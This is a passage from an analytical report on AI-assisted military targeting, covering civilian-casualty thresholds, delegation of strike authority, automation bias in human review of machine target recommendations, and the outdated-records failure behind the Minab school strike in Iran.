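A strike within the allowance may also breach the separate duty to minimise civilian harm. If the guard walks to the storehouse alone every Tuesday, the force could wait until then and perhaps kill no civilians. Some precautions do make an attack less likely to succeed. JTA describes an Islamic Jihad commander who escaped an attack in 2014 after warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023, a strike without warning killed him and 20 members of his extended family. Whether a warning was feasible in 2023 depends on facts that a limit of 20 does not reflect.

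The estimate is also an average, which can hide very different risks. A building that is empty four nights in five and shelters 60 people on the fifth holds 12 people on average. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the estimate is 12 deaths, but the actual number would be either 0 or 60. The commander needs to find out whether people are in the building on the night of the strike.

### Whether the number displaces judgement

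Dorsey treats the NCV as part of a trend of turning legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds. The trend began before AI, but Dorsey argues that software's speed and scale entrench it and make the results look more precise than they are. The number can also become an anchor. If the limit is 15, an estimate of 12 may seem moderate to someone who would otherwise have found 12 deaths shocking.

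Some evidence of this comes from the US campaign against the Islamic State. An intelligence source told BuzzFeed News that a special operations soldier had explained how his team decided when there were too many civilians: "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." The quotation is second-hand, and the soldier may have been summarising a fuller procedure. Taken literally, though, it means the team treated a rule about who may approve a strike as permission to carry it out.

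The military case for such numbers is that they restrain and standardise decisions. Without a limit, one commander might approve 20 expected civilian deaths on his own authority while another asked for guidance at two. The Joint Chiefs' instruction describes the estimation method as "simple and repeatable", so two trained analysts with the same data should get similar results. Adams says the US process often demands more than the law does. A limit of zero clearly does, because any strike expected to harm even one civilian needs higher approval.

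Years after the Pentagon dropped the NCV, some civilian advocates made a similar case for such limits. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the values forced a conversation about what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. The limits may not explain all of that improvement, since Adams notes that the United States sets low limits where it most needs civilian support, and commanders there have other reasons to be careful.

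Gersten, by contrast, thought a fixed number could not account for the confusion and speed of war, and that trained commanders should make the judgement themselves. He and Dorsey object to the number for similar reasons, although Gersten wanted to give commanders more freedom and Dorsey wants to protect civilians. Both objections are strongest when officers assume that any strike within the limit is acceptable. A low limit that only triggers a second opinion does little to replace judgement, because the first commander must still weigh every strike below it.

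### When hundreds of strikes fall below the number

Weighing the expected deaths against the military advantage is the step most likely to disappear at high volume. Software can instantly compare an estimate of deaths with a limit, but someone has to think about what the target is worth. If the examination of collateral damage that B. mentioned only compared the estimate with the limit of 15 or 20, nobody did that weighing. B.'s quoted remarks do not show whether the examination went further.

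Suppose software proposes 300 strikes in a day and estimates no civilian deaths from 200 of them, between one and 15 from 80, and more than 15 from the other 20. With a limit of zero, 100 requests go to the senior commander, who has 7.2 minutes for each in a 12-hour shift. With a limit of 15, only 20 requests go to the senior commander, who has 36 minutes for each. The worst cases get more attention, but the 80 strikes in the middle stay with a junior commander, who has 280 requests and about two and a half minutes for each. The law requires a proportionality judgement on all 80, and the junior commander will be tempted to rely on the limit instead of making one.

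High volume also spreads a single error across many strikes. Suppose the population tables assume six people in each flat, but displaced relatives have moved in and there are now nine. Every estimate is then a third too low. A strike listed at 12 deaths should be listed at 18, and every strike in those buildings with an estimate from 11 to 15 should be above the limit. The software would pass them all as within the junior commander's authority, so the senior commander would not see any of them.

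## Moving strike authority down the chain of command

Strike authority is the power to approve attacks, which a force assigns to a set level of command. A junior commander who approves strikes within a casualty allowance is using this authority. High strike rates push it towards lower ranks because a senior officer has time to decide only a limited number of requests. A general who spends ten minutes on each request can decide 72 in a 12-hour shift. At that pace, 342 targets a day, the average in Iran in 2026, would require five generals, and 1,000 a day would require fourteen.

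Delegation can therefore give each target more attention. If ten colonels share 300 requests equally, each has 24 minutes per request, whereas one general handling all 300 would have less than two and a half. But the gain shrinks if the force uses the extra capacity to strike more. With 100 requests each, the colonels have only about seven minutes per request. They may also know little about one another's strikes. If five colonels each receive one of the five relay stations from the earlier example, perhaps nobody will weigh the combined deaths against the loss of the whole network.

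### From a four-star general to commanders in the field

David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that US forces at the time could not drop a bomb without approval from the four-star general who ran Central Command. Deptula blames restrictive rules of engagement for the missed chance to kill Mullah Omar, while Gersten blamed a lawyer's objection. In both accounts, the strike was refused rather than delayed by a wait for approval, so a lower-ranking decision-maker would have changed the outcome only by being more willing to risk the lives of the people around Omar.

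The campaign against the Islamic State, which began in 2014, also started under tight central control. Planners told Deptula in 2015 that approval for a target could take more than 45 days. He attributes the delay to a rule that barred attacks on some targets unless forces were completely certain of causing no collateral damage. Beckett found other causes besides the repeated vetting, including shortages of analysts and surveillance aircraft. Delegation can shorten the vetting but doesn't relieve those shortages.

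Until late 2015, nearly all strikes that might endanger civilians needed approval from Central Command's headquarters in Florida. Central Command then gradually passed this authority to the task force running the campaign. According to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016), the final decision sometimes rested with the task force's commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, and sometimes with lower-ranking officers, depending on how many civilians were at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* adds that MacFarland's deputy could also decide. The Pentagon wanted faster strikes because a militant leader on an open road might be gone before approval came from Florida. Its spokesman in Baghdad, Steve Warren, denied that the change would mean more civilian casualties.

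Warren also explained that higher headquarters might stop reviewing a type of target, such as oil trucks, once it had seen enough of them. That is a sensible way to settle whether oil trucks are lawful targets, but headquarters can't tell from earlier approvals who is near the next truck.

A directive in December 2016 went further, so that some coalition troops no longer needed a "strike cell" in Baghdad to clear each strike they requested. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the change allowed Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, MacFarland's successor, to delegate authority, and that he did so. President Trump gave commanders still more freedom in 2017. Townsend told TIME that this let them fight "in a more aggressive manner".

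### What may stay behind

An order can quickly move strike authority to a lower commander, but the people who supported the previous decision-maker do not automatically move too. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) explains that the Baghdad strike cell gave aircraft information about the target area, confirmed that the enemy was there and recommended how to strike. The organisation argued that without this step, coalition aircraft could bomb crowded areas with less information and less time to find out how many civilians were present.

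The Pentagon replied that there had been "no loosening of the rules of engagement". Townsend called the changes relatively minor and said that they had played no role in the rise in civilian casualties, according to The Washington Times (2017). The rules may have stayed the same, but a force can keep its rules and still remove someone who checks whether strikes comply with them. Trained controllers kept the power to clear each weapons release. But the Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, cites better evaluation as a reason to send riskier strikes to senior commanders.

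A rule that sends risky strikes to senior commanders for approval works only if someone notices the risk. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 US assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In September 2015, while Central Command still held most strike authority, US forces bombed two homes in Mosul and killed four civilians. Analysts had taken the site for an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside it opened and closed a gate for vehicles. A later review found that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity. Analysts who mistake a home for a military office will expect few civilian deaths, so a rule based on expected deaths may never send the strike up to a general.

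Accountability moves with the authority, at least formally. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that in US doctrine, commanders answer for everything their units do, whatever their lawyers advised. But holding a commander to account requires someone to find out what happened. At Baghuz in Syria in 2019, a US ground commander authorised strikes after receiving mistaken confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Hathaway and Khan note that the unit that ordered the strikes also assessed the civilian casualties. When the incident became public two years after the strikes, Central Command judged the bombing lawful and put the toll at 16 fighters and four civilians, without classifying another 60 dead as civilians.

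### Mosul and Raqqa

The deadly Mosul strike of 17 March 2017 drew attention to the December directive, but the strike is weak evidence against delegating to junior officers because a general approved it. He lacked information that people in the neighbourhood had. A former occupant told Human Rights Watch that Islamic State fighters had ordered at least 45 families out of a four-block area, and that by 15 March about 140 people had gathered in one large house. A higher headquarters might have insisted on waiting until the weather allowed video surveillance, but that is speculation.

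The same battle also offers evidence for delegation. *The Role of U.S. Airpower in Defeating ISIS*, by the US research organisation RAND, reports that the Islamic State used ten to 15 car bombs a day against the Iraqi offensive in Mosul, and almost 80% of them succeeded. The offensive nearly stopped. Coalition aircraft cratered roads every night for several weeks, while intelligence staff worked out who was building the bombs and where the group stored explosives. The staff produced vetted targets within 24 to 48 hours, and the share of car bombs that caused damage fell to 20%. RAND says delegated authority and US advisers at the front both helped, but it does not separate their effects from those of the craters or the intelligence work. Delegated authority could still rest with a senior officer. The U.S. Army's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes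 staff briefing target files to a two-star general during the campaign.

Analysts agree less about whether tight control prolonged the war as a whole. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an airpower think tank whose dean is Deptula, argues that excessively strict rules and the failure to strike hard in Syria from the start prolonged the campaign, possibly by two years or more. RAND concluded that more aggressive air operations might have brought victory slightly sooner but probably would not have changed the timeline much, because local forces had to retake the ground. RAND's explanation seems more convincing for a war in which aircraft supported local ground forces. Even by the Mitchell Institute's account, much of the delay came from strategy and rules, which delegation alone would not have changed.

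RAND also studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa at the Pentagon's request, interviewing more than 80 people and reviewing thousands of pages of military records. Irving's *Civilian Casualties*, a RAND article on the study, reports that the vast majority of airstrikes were dynamic. When snipers pinned down Syrian partner forces, US planners often had only minutes to assess a target and look for civilians. Aerial surveillance could not show people sheltering in basements. The partner forces often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than lose more fighters searching it for one sniper. They had a closer view of the street than anyone in a headquarters, but they also had a strong reason to want the strike.

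The Pentagon acknowledged that US strikes had probably killed 178 civilians in Raqqa, while outside organisations attributed 744 civilian deaths to them. According to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), RAND found that the United States and its allies had followed the laws of war. RAND did not measure how much of the harm came from delegating strike authority, and it also blamed limited intelligence and the decision to encircle the city.

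Its findings on what happened after strikes are more relevant to delegated authority. Officials dismissed reports of deaths at a former school because surveillance images showed no clear evidence of civilians in the rubble, but Human Rights Watch later named 40 people killed there. Units often never learned the outcome of casualty assessments. A local commander who isn't told about earlier mistakes may keep approving similar strikes. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND recommended collecting strike data in a single programme.

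### Gaza in 2023 and Iran in 2026

Israel moved strike authority down the chain of command at the start of the Gaza war. The October 2023 order reported by the New York Times let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army maintains that its conduct remained lawful. It says human analysts make the final decisions on targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

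The US delegated strike authority over about six months in 2015 and 2016, partly for types of target that headquarters had already reviewed many times. Israeli officers received new authority in the same month that, by Abraham's account, the army extended its strikes to junior operatives and began adopting names from Lavender. If both reports are right, many of these officers had to decide large numbers of unfamiliar cases with few earlier decisions to guide them.

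They may also have found it hard to refuse superiors who, as B. recalled, shouted for more targets. An officer who depends on those superiors for promotion is less able to resist than a general, although Netanyahu's reported question to the chief of staff suggests that generals face pressure too.

US officials have repeatedly said that people still make the final decision to strike, but they seldom specify which people. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed the authenticity of the declaration that US forces had struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. No single commander could have examined them all at that pace, so either several officers shared the decisions or senior officers approved many targets in advance or in lists. Advance approval is plausible for at least the first day, since Maven had reportedly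 proposed hundreds of targets before the war began, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said there were "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war. The remark suggests impatience with restrictions, but it does not show what rank of officer approved strikes or where those officers' lawyers worked. Those facts matter more to the legal assessment than a general assurance that a human made the decision.

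### The supply of legal advice

The US armed services have about 5,000 lawyers on active duty, or roughly 0.4% of their personnel. Baker and colleagues write that these lawyers, called judge advocates, serve at almost every level of command but also prosecute crimes, draft wills and review contracts. In Smith's *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026), an Army lawyer reports that brigade lawyers at a US training centre were rarely in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting, and were often in the main command post or further back. This account comes from one interview about exercises, but it shows how strike authority could pass to a small forward headquarters with no lawyer present.

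In early 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026) reports that, when asked about the dismissals, he described the officers as "roadblocks" to the president's orders. West, who writes for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, argues that the dismissals warned every lawyer below them that unwelcome advice could end a career. Any effect on individual strikes is indirect because, as Baker and colleagues point out, these top lawyers recruit and train the lawyers who advise field commanders on operations, but do not advise the commanders themselves. US law also forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with independent legal advice, and Congress has since required the defence secretary to explain any such dismissal to it within five days.

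The Pentagon has also sent military lawyers to civilian work. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 of them, or 12% of the active-duty total, to serve as temporary immigration judges. Dozens more went to federal prosecutors' offices. By May 2026, he had announced a review of the military's legal services because, he said, the existing arrangement had "pulled critical judge advocates away from what matters most", which was advising commanders in the fight. A later memo assigned federal litigation to civilian lawyers. West calls Hegseth's reasoning contradictory, since his own policies had moved lawyers away from commanders. The review's aim is still reasonable, and if the services free lawyers from other work, field commanders could get more legal advice than before.

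Smith, a military officer, proposes making commanders less dependent on having a lawyer nearby. The proposal is not Army policy. In a large war against a well-armed state, radio traffic can expose a command post to attack, and a unit may lose contact with its legal adviser. Smith therefore wants to remove the legal step between the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that strikes it. Lawyers would train officers beforehand to apply the law within permissive rules of engagement, which would require more Army lawyers. Smith says lawyers would still have a role, but acknowledges that the plan conflicts with a requirement to keep legal advice reasonably accessible.

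Training could work well for a strike on a tank column in open country, where a prepared officer may have few legal questions. It is a poor substitute for legal advice when the target is a house that a junior fighter shares with two families, because the officer must judge unclear evidence and weigh civilian deaths against a small military advantage. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands of targets a day or more, mostly infrastructure and military leaders, and some of those leaders would be in deep bunkers far from civilians. An anonymous defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage greatly increases the risk to civilians. Both could be right about different targets in the same war, so a force could let trained officers decide the clear cases alone and have them consult a lawyer on the others.

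### Whether the officer can do what the law requires

Because Article 57 applies at every rank, delegation is lawful as long as the officer who receives the authority can carry out the duties that come with it. A captain who has watched a rocket launcher on live video for twenty minutes may be better placed to decide than a general. But a colonel who receives sixty names and addresses without access to the underlying intercepts cannot verify any of them. Headquarters should send the evidence or keep the decision itself if either is feasible.

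Senior officers who delegate strike authority also keep some responsibility. Because they plan operations, their duty of constant care could reasonably cover how they distribute decisions, although the content of that duty is unsettled. Hathaway and Khan add that a state may have a duty to try to prevent violations even when no individual is criminally responsible for them. A state that repeatedly finds the same kind of mistake in its casualty assessments therefore cannot leave the problem to the individual officers who approve strikes.

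Local commanders can strike targets that would escape during a long approval process, and some know the area far better than a distant headquarters. But their standards will vary. If ten officers make the decisions, one may refuse a third of the requests and another almost none. The difference could reflect the quality of the files, the caution of the officers or pressure from above. A headquarters that counts only strikes will see the second officer as more productive. To find out whether that officer is also less careful, it has to compare the files that each officer approved and refused.

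## How well people check machine recommendations under time pressure

An approved target file looks the same whether reviewers examined the evidence or just agreed with the software. Article 57 requires a genuine effort to verify each target, so formal human approval satisfies it only if someone examined the evidence.

Reviewers can fail to check a machine's recommendations properly without noticing. Automation bias may lead them to accept a nomination that the evidence contradicts. Anchoring is a subtler problem, in which people who see a machine's estimate tend to stay close to it even when they form their own view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is about AI oversight in general, describes how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. Reviewers may also consider only what the screen shows, and so miss a reason to reject a target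 that is in a report nobody has opened. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, connect this tendency with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is".

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The consequences of aversion depend on the advice. Refusing a correct target nomination usually means losing a military opportunity, but ignoring a correct warning about a clinic may get patients killed.

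### Experiments on identifying targets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

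In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public.

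Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish that. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public. Their results were still better after adjustment for both differences, but West Point selects its students, so selection could also explain the gap.

The algorithm aversion figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. It describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets in five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials before filtering, and the paper counts 516. The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was right and the AI agreed with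 it. This makes the figure weak evidence of how often people reject good advice.

People deferred far more in an earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw a rapid series of images, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot or on-screen agent agreed or disagreed at random, and participants decided again before choosing whether to fire a missile. When the agent disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%, respectively.

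Uncertainty probably explains this result. Lack of time doesn't, because participants could take as long as they liked over these decisions. People who changed their first answer had been less confident in it than people who kept theirs, and the symbol that would have settled the question was no longer visible. In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, participants had enough visual information to check the advice. The two studies differ in other ways too, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to military procedure. Still, the comparison suggests that access to the evidence matters a great deal. An analyst who can play the intercepted call is in a position like the cadets', while one who sees only a score of 85 has little to check it against.

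A written explanation of the score may not help a reviewer check it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on an AI's predictions more often when given explanations, but much of the increase came in trials where the AI was wrong, and the participants' accuracy did not improve. A fluent paragraph on why a man is probably a fighter could make a reviewer less likely to read the messages it is based on.

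### What a time limit changes

A medical study tested time pressure more directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images they worked against a ten-second countdown.

In 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, a wrong AI figure moved someone from the correct side of a medically important threshold to the wrong side. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, although 19 such cases in each condition are too few to rule out a difference. But the mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. In their final estimates, people under the countdown also gave more weight to the AI's figure (0.48 instead of 0.41) and less to their own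 earlier estimate (0.50 instead of 0.57).

Under the countdown, the AI also reduced people's mean error from 15.3 points to 12.2. But at the threshold it corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. A hurried reviewer may therefore be more accurate with a tool and still be poor at catching its errors. For a duty to verify each target, catching those errors matters as much as average accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure makes people rely more on automated tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers, calls the evidence for this effect "robust". Rosbach and colleagues consider the findings mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. They also point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases, which a countdown on a single image may not reproduce. Targeting staff, too, usually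 feel pressed because they have many targets to review.

Experts seem somewhat less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. These results give some reason to expect trained analysts to do better than Holbrook's volunteers.

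High stakes may do less than one would hope to stop people from following wrong machine recommendations. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Weighing lives with an adviser

A proportionality judgment has no right answer to check it against, so an adviser's influence is harder to detect. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the same adviser then recommended protecting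 civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence, so the result is evidence about advice in general. The dilemma differs from the legal test, and some cadets may have changed their answers partly because the researchers kept asking. But one program may give hundreds of officers the same kind of recommendation and push all their judgements in the same direction, whereas a headquarters with several human advisers will hear different opinions.

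Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, used a computer simulation to study proportionality. They had no human participants and did not observe any real assessments. In their invented scenario, a planner and an AI agent have an hour to assess a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospital data links. The researchers assigned starting values to quantities such as human expertise (0.50), AI competence (0.40), trust (0.40) and the authority delegated to the AI (0.20), then used equations to update them from moment to moment.

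For about half an hour, the members of the simulated team learned from each other and the proportionality score stayed slightly above zero. Then trust collapsed under high uncertainty, the simulation withdrew the AI's authority, and the score turned negative. The score was positive for only 44% of the planning window, which Maathuis and Cools treat as a reason to delay, replan or abort the attack.

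The 44% depends heavily on how they built the model. Military advantage in it rises and falls partly with the AI's authority, although disabling an air-defence network is worth the same to an attacker however much the planner trusts the software. The equation for mental workload is also odd:

Change in workload = θ₁ × (rate of incoming tasks) − θ₂ × (1 − AI authority)

The θs are fixed weights. The first term makes workload grow as tasks arrive faster, which is plausible. But the second, as printed, makes workload fall faster when the human does more of the work by hand, whereas the paper describes delegation as relieving workload. The simulation also covers only one attack, so it can't show what happens to a planner's judgement over a hundred. It is most useful for illustrating how an assessment that was acceptable early in planning can become unacceptable within the hour. Judging legality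 by a score is also close to the habit of computation that Dorsey warns about.

### Speed, scale and bias in combination

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed, scale, system errors and cognitive bias can each weaken the precautions that Article 57 requires, and that these problems are more serious in combination. They argue that together the problems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

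If reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes when hurried, wrong approvals grow faster than the number of proposed targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day, ten of them wrong, and reviewers catch eight of the ten and approve the other two. If the software proposes 1,000 a day at the same error rate and hurried reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, they approve 50 wrong targets. That is 25 times as many wrong approvals from ten times as many proposals.

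The experiments support parts of this argument. They show that people anchor on machine advice, and in the pathology study a time limit strengthened the effect. They don't establish how much a reviewer's ability to catch errors falls as the number of cases grows, and the 25-fold increase depends on the size of that fall.

Dorsey and Bo draw on disputed reports of Israeli practice in Gaza. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE cites the checks the army requires and says that legal advisers review the factual claims as well as the law. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Amoroso and colleagues rely on those reports to conclude that the practice breached the duty to take precautions, so their conclusion depends on how reliable the underlying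 testimony is.

Radar operators warning of a nuclear attack are short of time because missiles arrive within half an hour. In a targeting cell, superiors can create the shortage by demanding that people keep pace with the machine. In any armed force, an officer who overrides the software could take the blame if that goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation could blame the software. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "procedural façade of control".

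Anna Rosalie Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that requiring reviewers to take more time may reduce the risk of deference but is unlikely to be enough. She gives the example of a civilian with a disability whose unusual gait leads software to flag them as a threat. A reviewer who shares the assumptions about normal movement built into the software may miss the mistake even in a long review.

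### How to tell whether reviewers examine cases

No experiment described here resembles a shift in a targeting cell. The cadets judged ten aircraft, Holbrook's participants judged twelve targets, and the pathologists judged 20 images per round. Ten reviewers who share 1,000 targets have 100 each. Few studies test legal advisers or use real target files, in which sources conflict and some are missing. In both target-identification studies, participants gave their own answer before receiving advice, a step that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the known remedies for deference. Reviewers who start from a finished nomination lack that protection, so they could defer more than the participants in these experiments did.

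Armed forces could learn more from their own records, starting with the share of nominations that reviewers reject. If 10% of a list of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 4% of the list, they approve at least 60 wrong nominations, even if every rejection is correct.

A higher rejection rate is weak evidence that reviewers are checking well. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 target nominations, 100 of them wrong, and each rejects 100. The first rejects 80 wrong nominations and 20 correct ones, and so approves 20 mistakes. The second, who is guessing, rejects 10 wrong nominations and 90 correct ones, and so approves 90 mistakes.

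To tell them apart, a force has to know how many errors each reviewer catches. It could plant files with known mistakes among the real ones, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone can order a strike. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planted cases for reviewers of AI agents because they work even when the reviewer's judgement has deteriorated. It also suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. If an officer approves 85% of files in the first hour and 98% of files of similar quality in the eleventh, the officer has probably stopped examining them.

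Auditors should also recheck a sample of approvals, because a force that studies only rejections will never find the mistakes its reviewers missed. Preferably, the auditors should not have worked with the software. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had used a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Auditors also need sources that the first reviewers did not use. If every record they consult contains the same outdated entry, as may have happened before US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, even a careful second check will confirm the mistake.

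## Outdated intelligence and the Minab school strike

On the first morning of the Iran war, US missiles almost certainly hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab because US targeting records still listed its building as part of a naval base. A reviewer who checked the strike request against those records would have found that they matched, but both would have been wrong because the school had been separate from the base for at least nine years.

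### How target records go out of date

Intelligence agencies collect records on airfields, depots and headquarters in countries their militaries may one day fight. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees two such databases, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the newer Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Years can pass before anyone uses an entry to plan a strike, and a building's use may change in that time even though its coordinates stay correct.

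Agencies therefore revalidate targets by having an analyst check whether the object is still what the entry describes. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate every developed target, meaning one with a full file, every three to five years. The analyst said that staff updated the Iranian files far less often and routinely warned senior personnel, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

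A review backlog builds up easily. Suppose an agency has to review each of its 20,000 developed targets every four years, which means 5,000 reviews a year. If its analysts manage 2,000, a full round takes ten years. In peacetime the delay has few visible consequences, because nobody is using the entries to carry out strikes. In a war, software can turn the same entries into target lists within minutes, and the person reading a list may not see how old each entry is.

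### What the missiles hit

Airwars (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the strike. At least two missiles hit the two-storey Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February, between about 11:15 and 11:20 a.m. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents had half an hour's notice or less. After the first explosion, staff moved a group of children to the prayer room, which the second missile hit.

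Airwars identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and recorded at least 95 wounded. Woodcock and Dorsey also report at least 157 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. Iranian state media first reported 168 dead, but in April the Minab prosecutor revised the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. According to AP (2026), the strike was the deadliest reported in the war.

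President Trump at first blamed Iran. But weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

The school building once stood inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Yuan (2026), summarising a CNN investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the yard. Airwars recounts that Reuters also found playground markings, a local business listing, a school website with photographs of the pupils, and coloured walls that were visible from space by 2018.

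The missiles also hit at least six buildings in the base next door. A single missile aimed at one of them could have gone astray, but two hits on the school suggest that someone had chosen it as an aim point.

### How the error survived

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. That may explain why a building on the edge of a naval base got little attention.

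An analyst had questioned the assessment as early as 2019, according to public reporting cited in Senator Tim Kaine's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Kaine, 2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database. Kaine writes that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

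The former DIA analyst described reviews that staff never carried out, while Kaine describes reviews that took place but missed the error. Both could be true of a large database. If Kaine is right about Minab, a stricter review schedule might not have helped, because an analyst who revalidates an entry by rereading the old file will confirm the old mistake. The new review date may also make the entry look more reliable.

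The last opportunity came shortly before the war. Yuan recounts that, according to CNN's sources, Pentagon leaders were pressing officers for targets, so staff first updated "high-tier" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft that directly threatened US forces. Many lower-tier entries remained out of date, some by ten years. Both databases carried warnings that the Iranian information needed updating before use. According to Common Dreams' summary of the same investigation, senior officers received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. The sources said commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

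These sources are anonymous, and some may want to shift blame from the intelligence agencies to the commanders. The DIA referred CNN's questions to the Pentagon. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the databases, a spokesperson answered in general terms that its analysts do thorough work.

### The unpublished investigation

By 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress.

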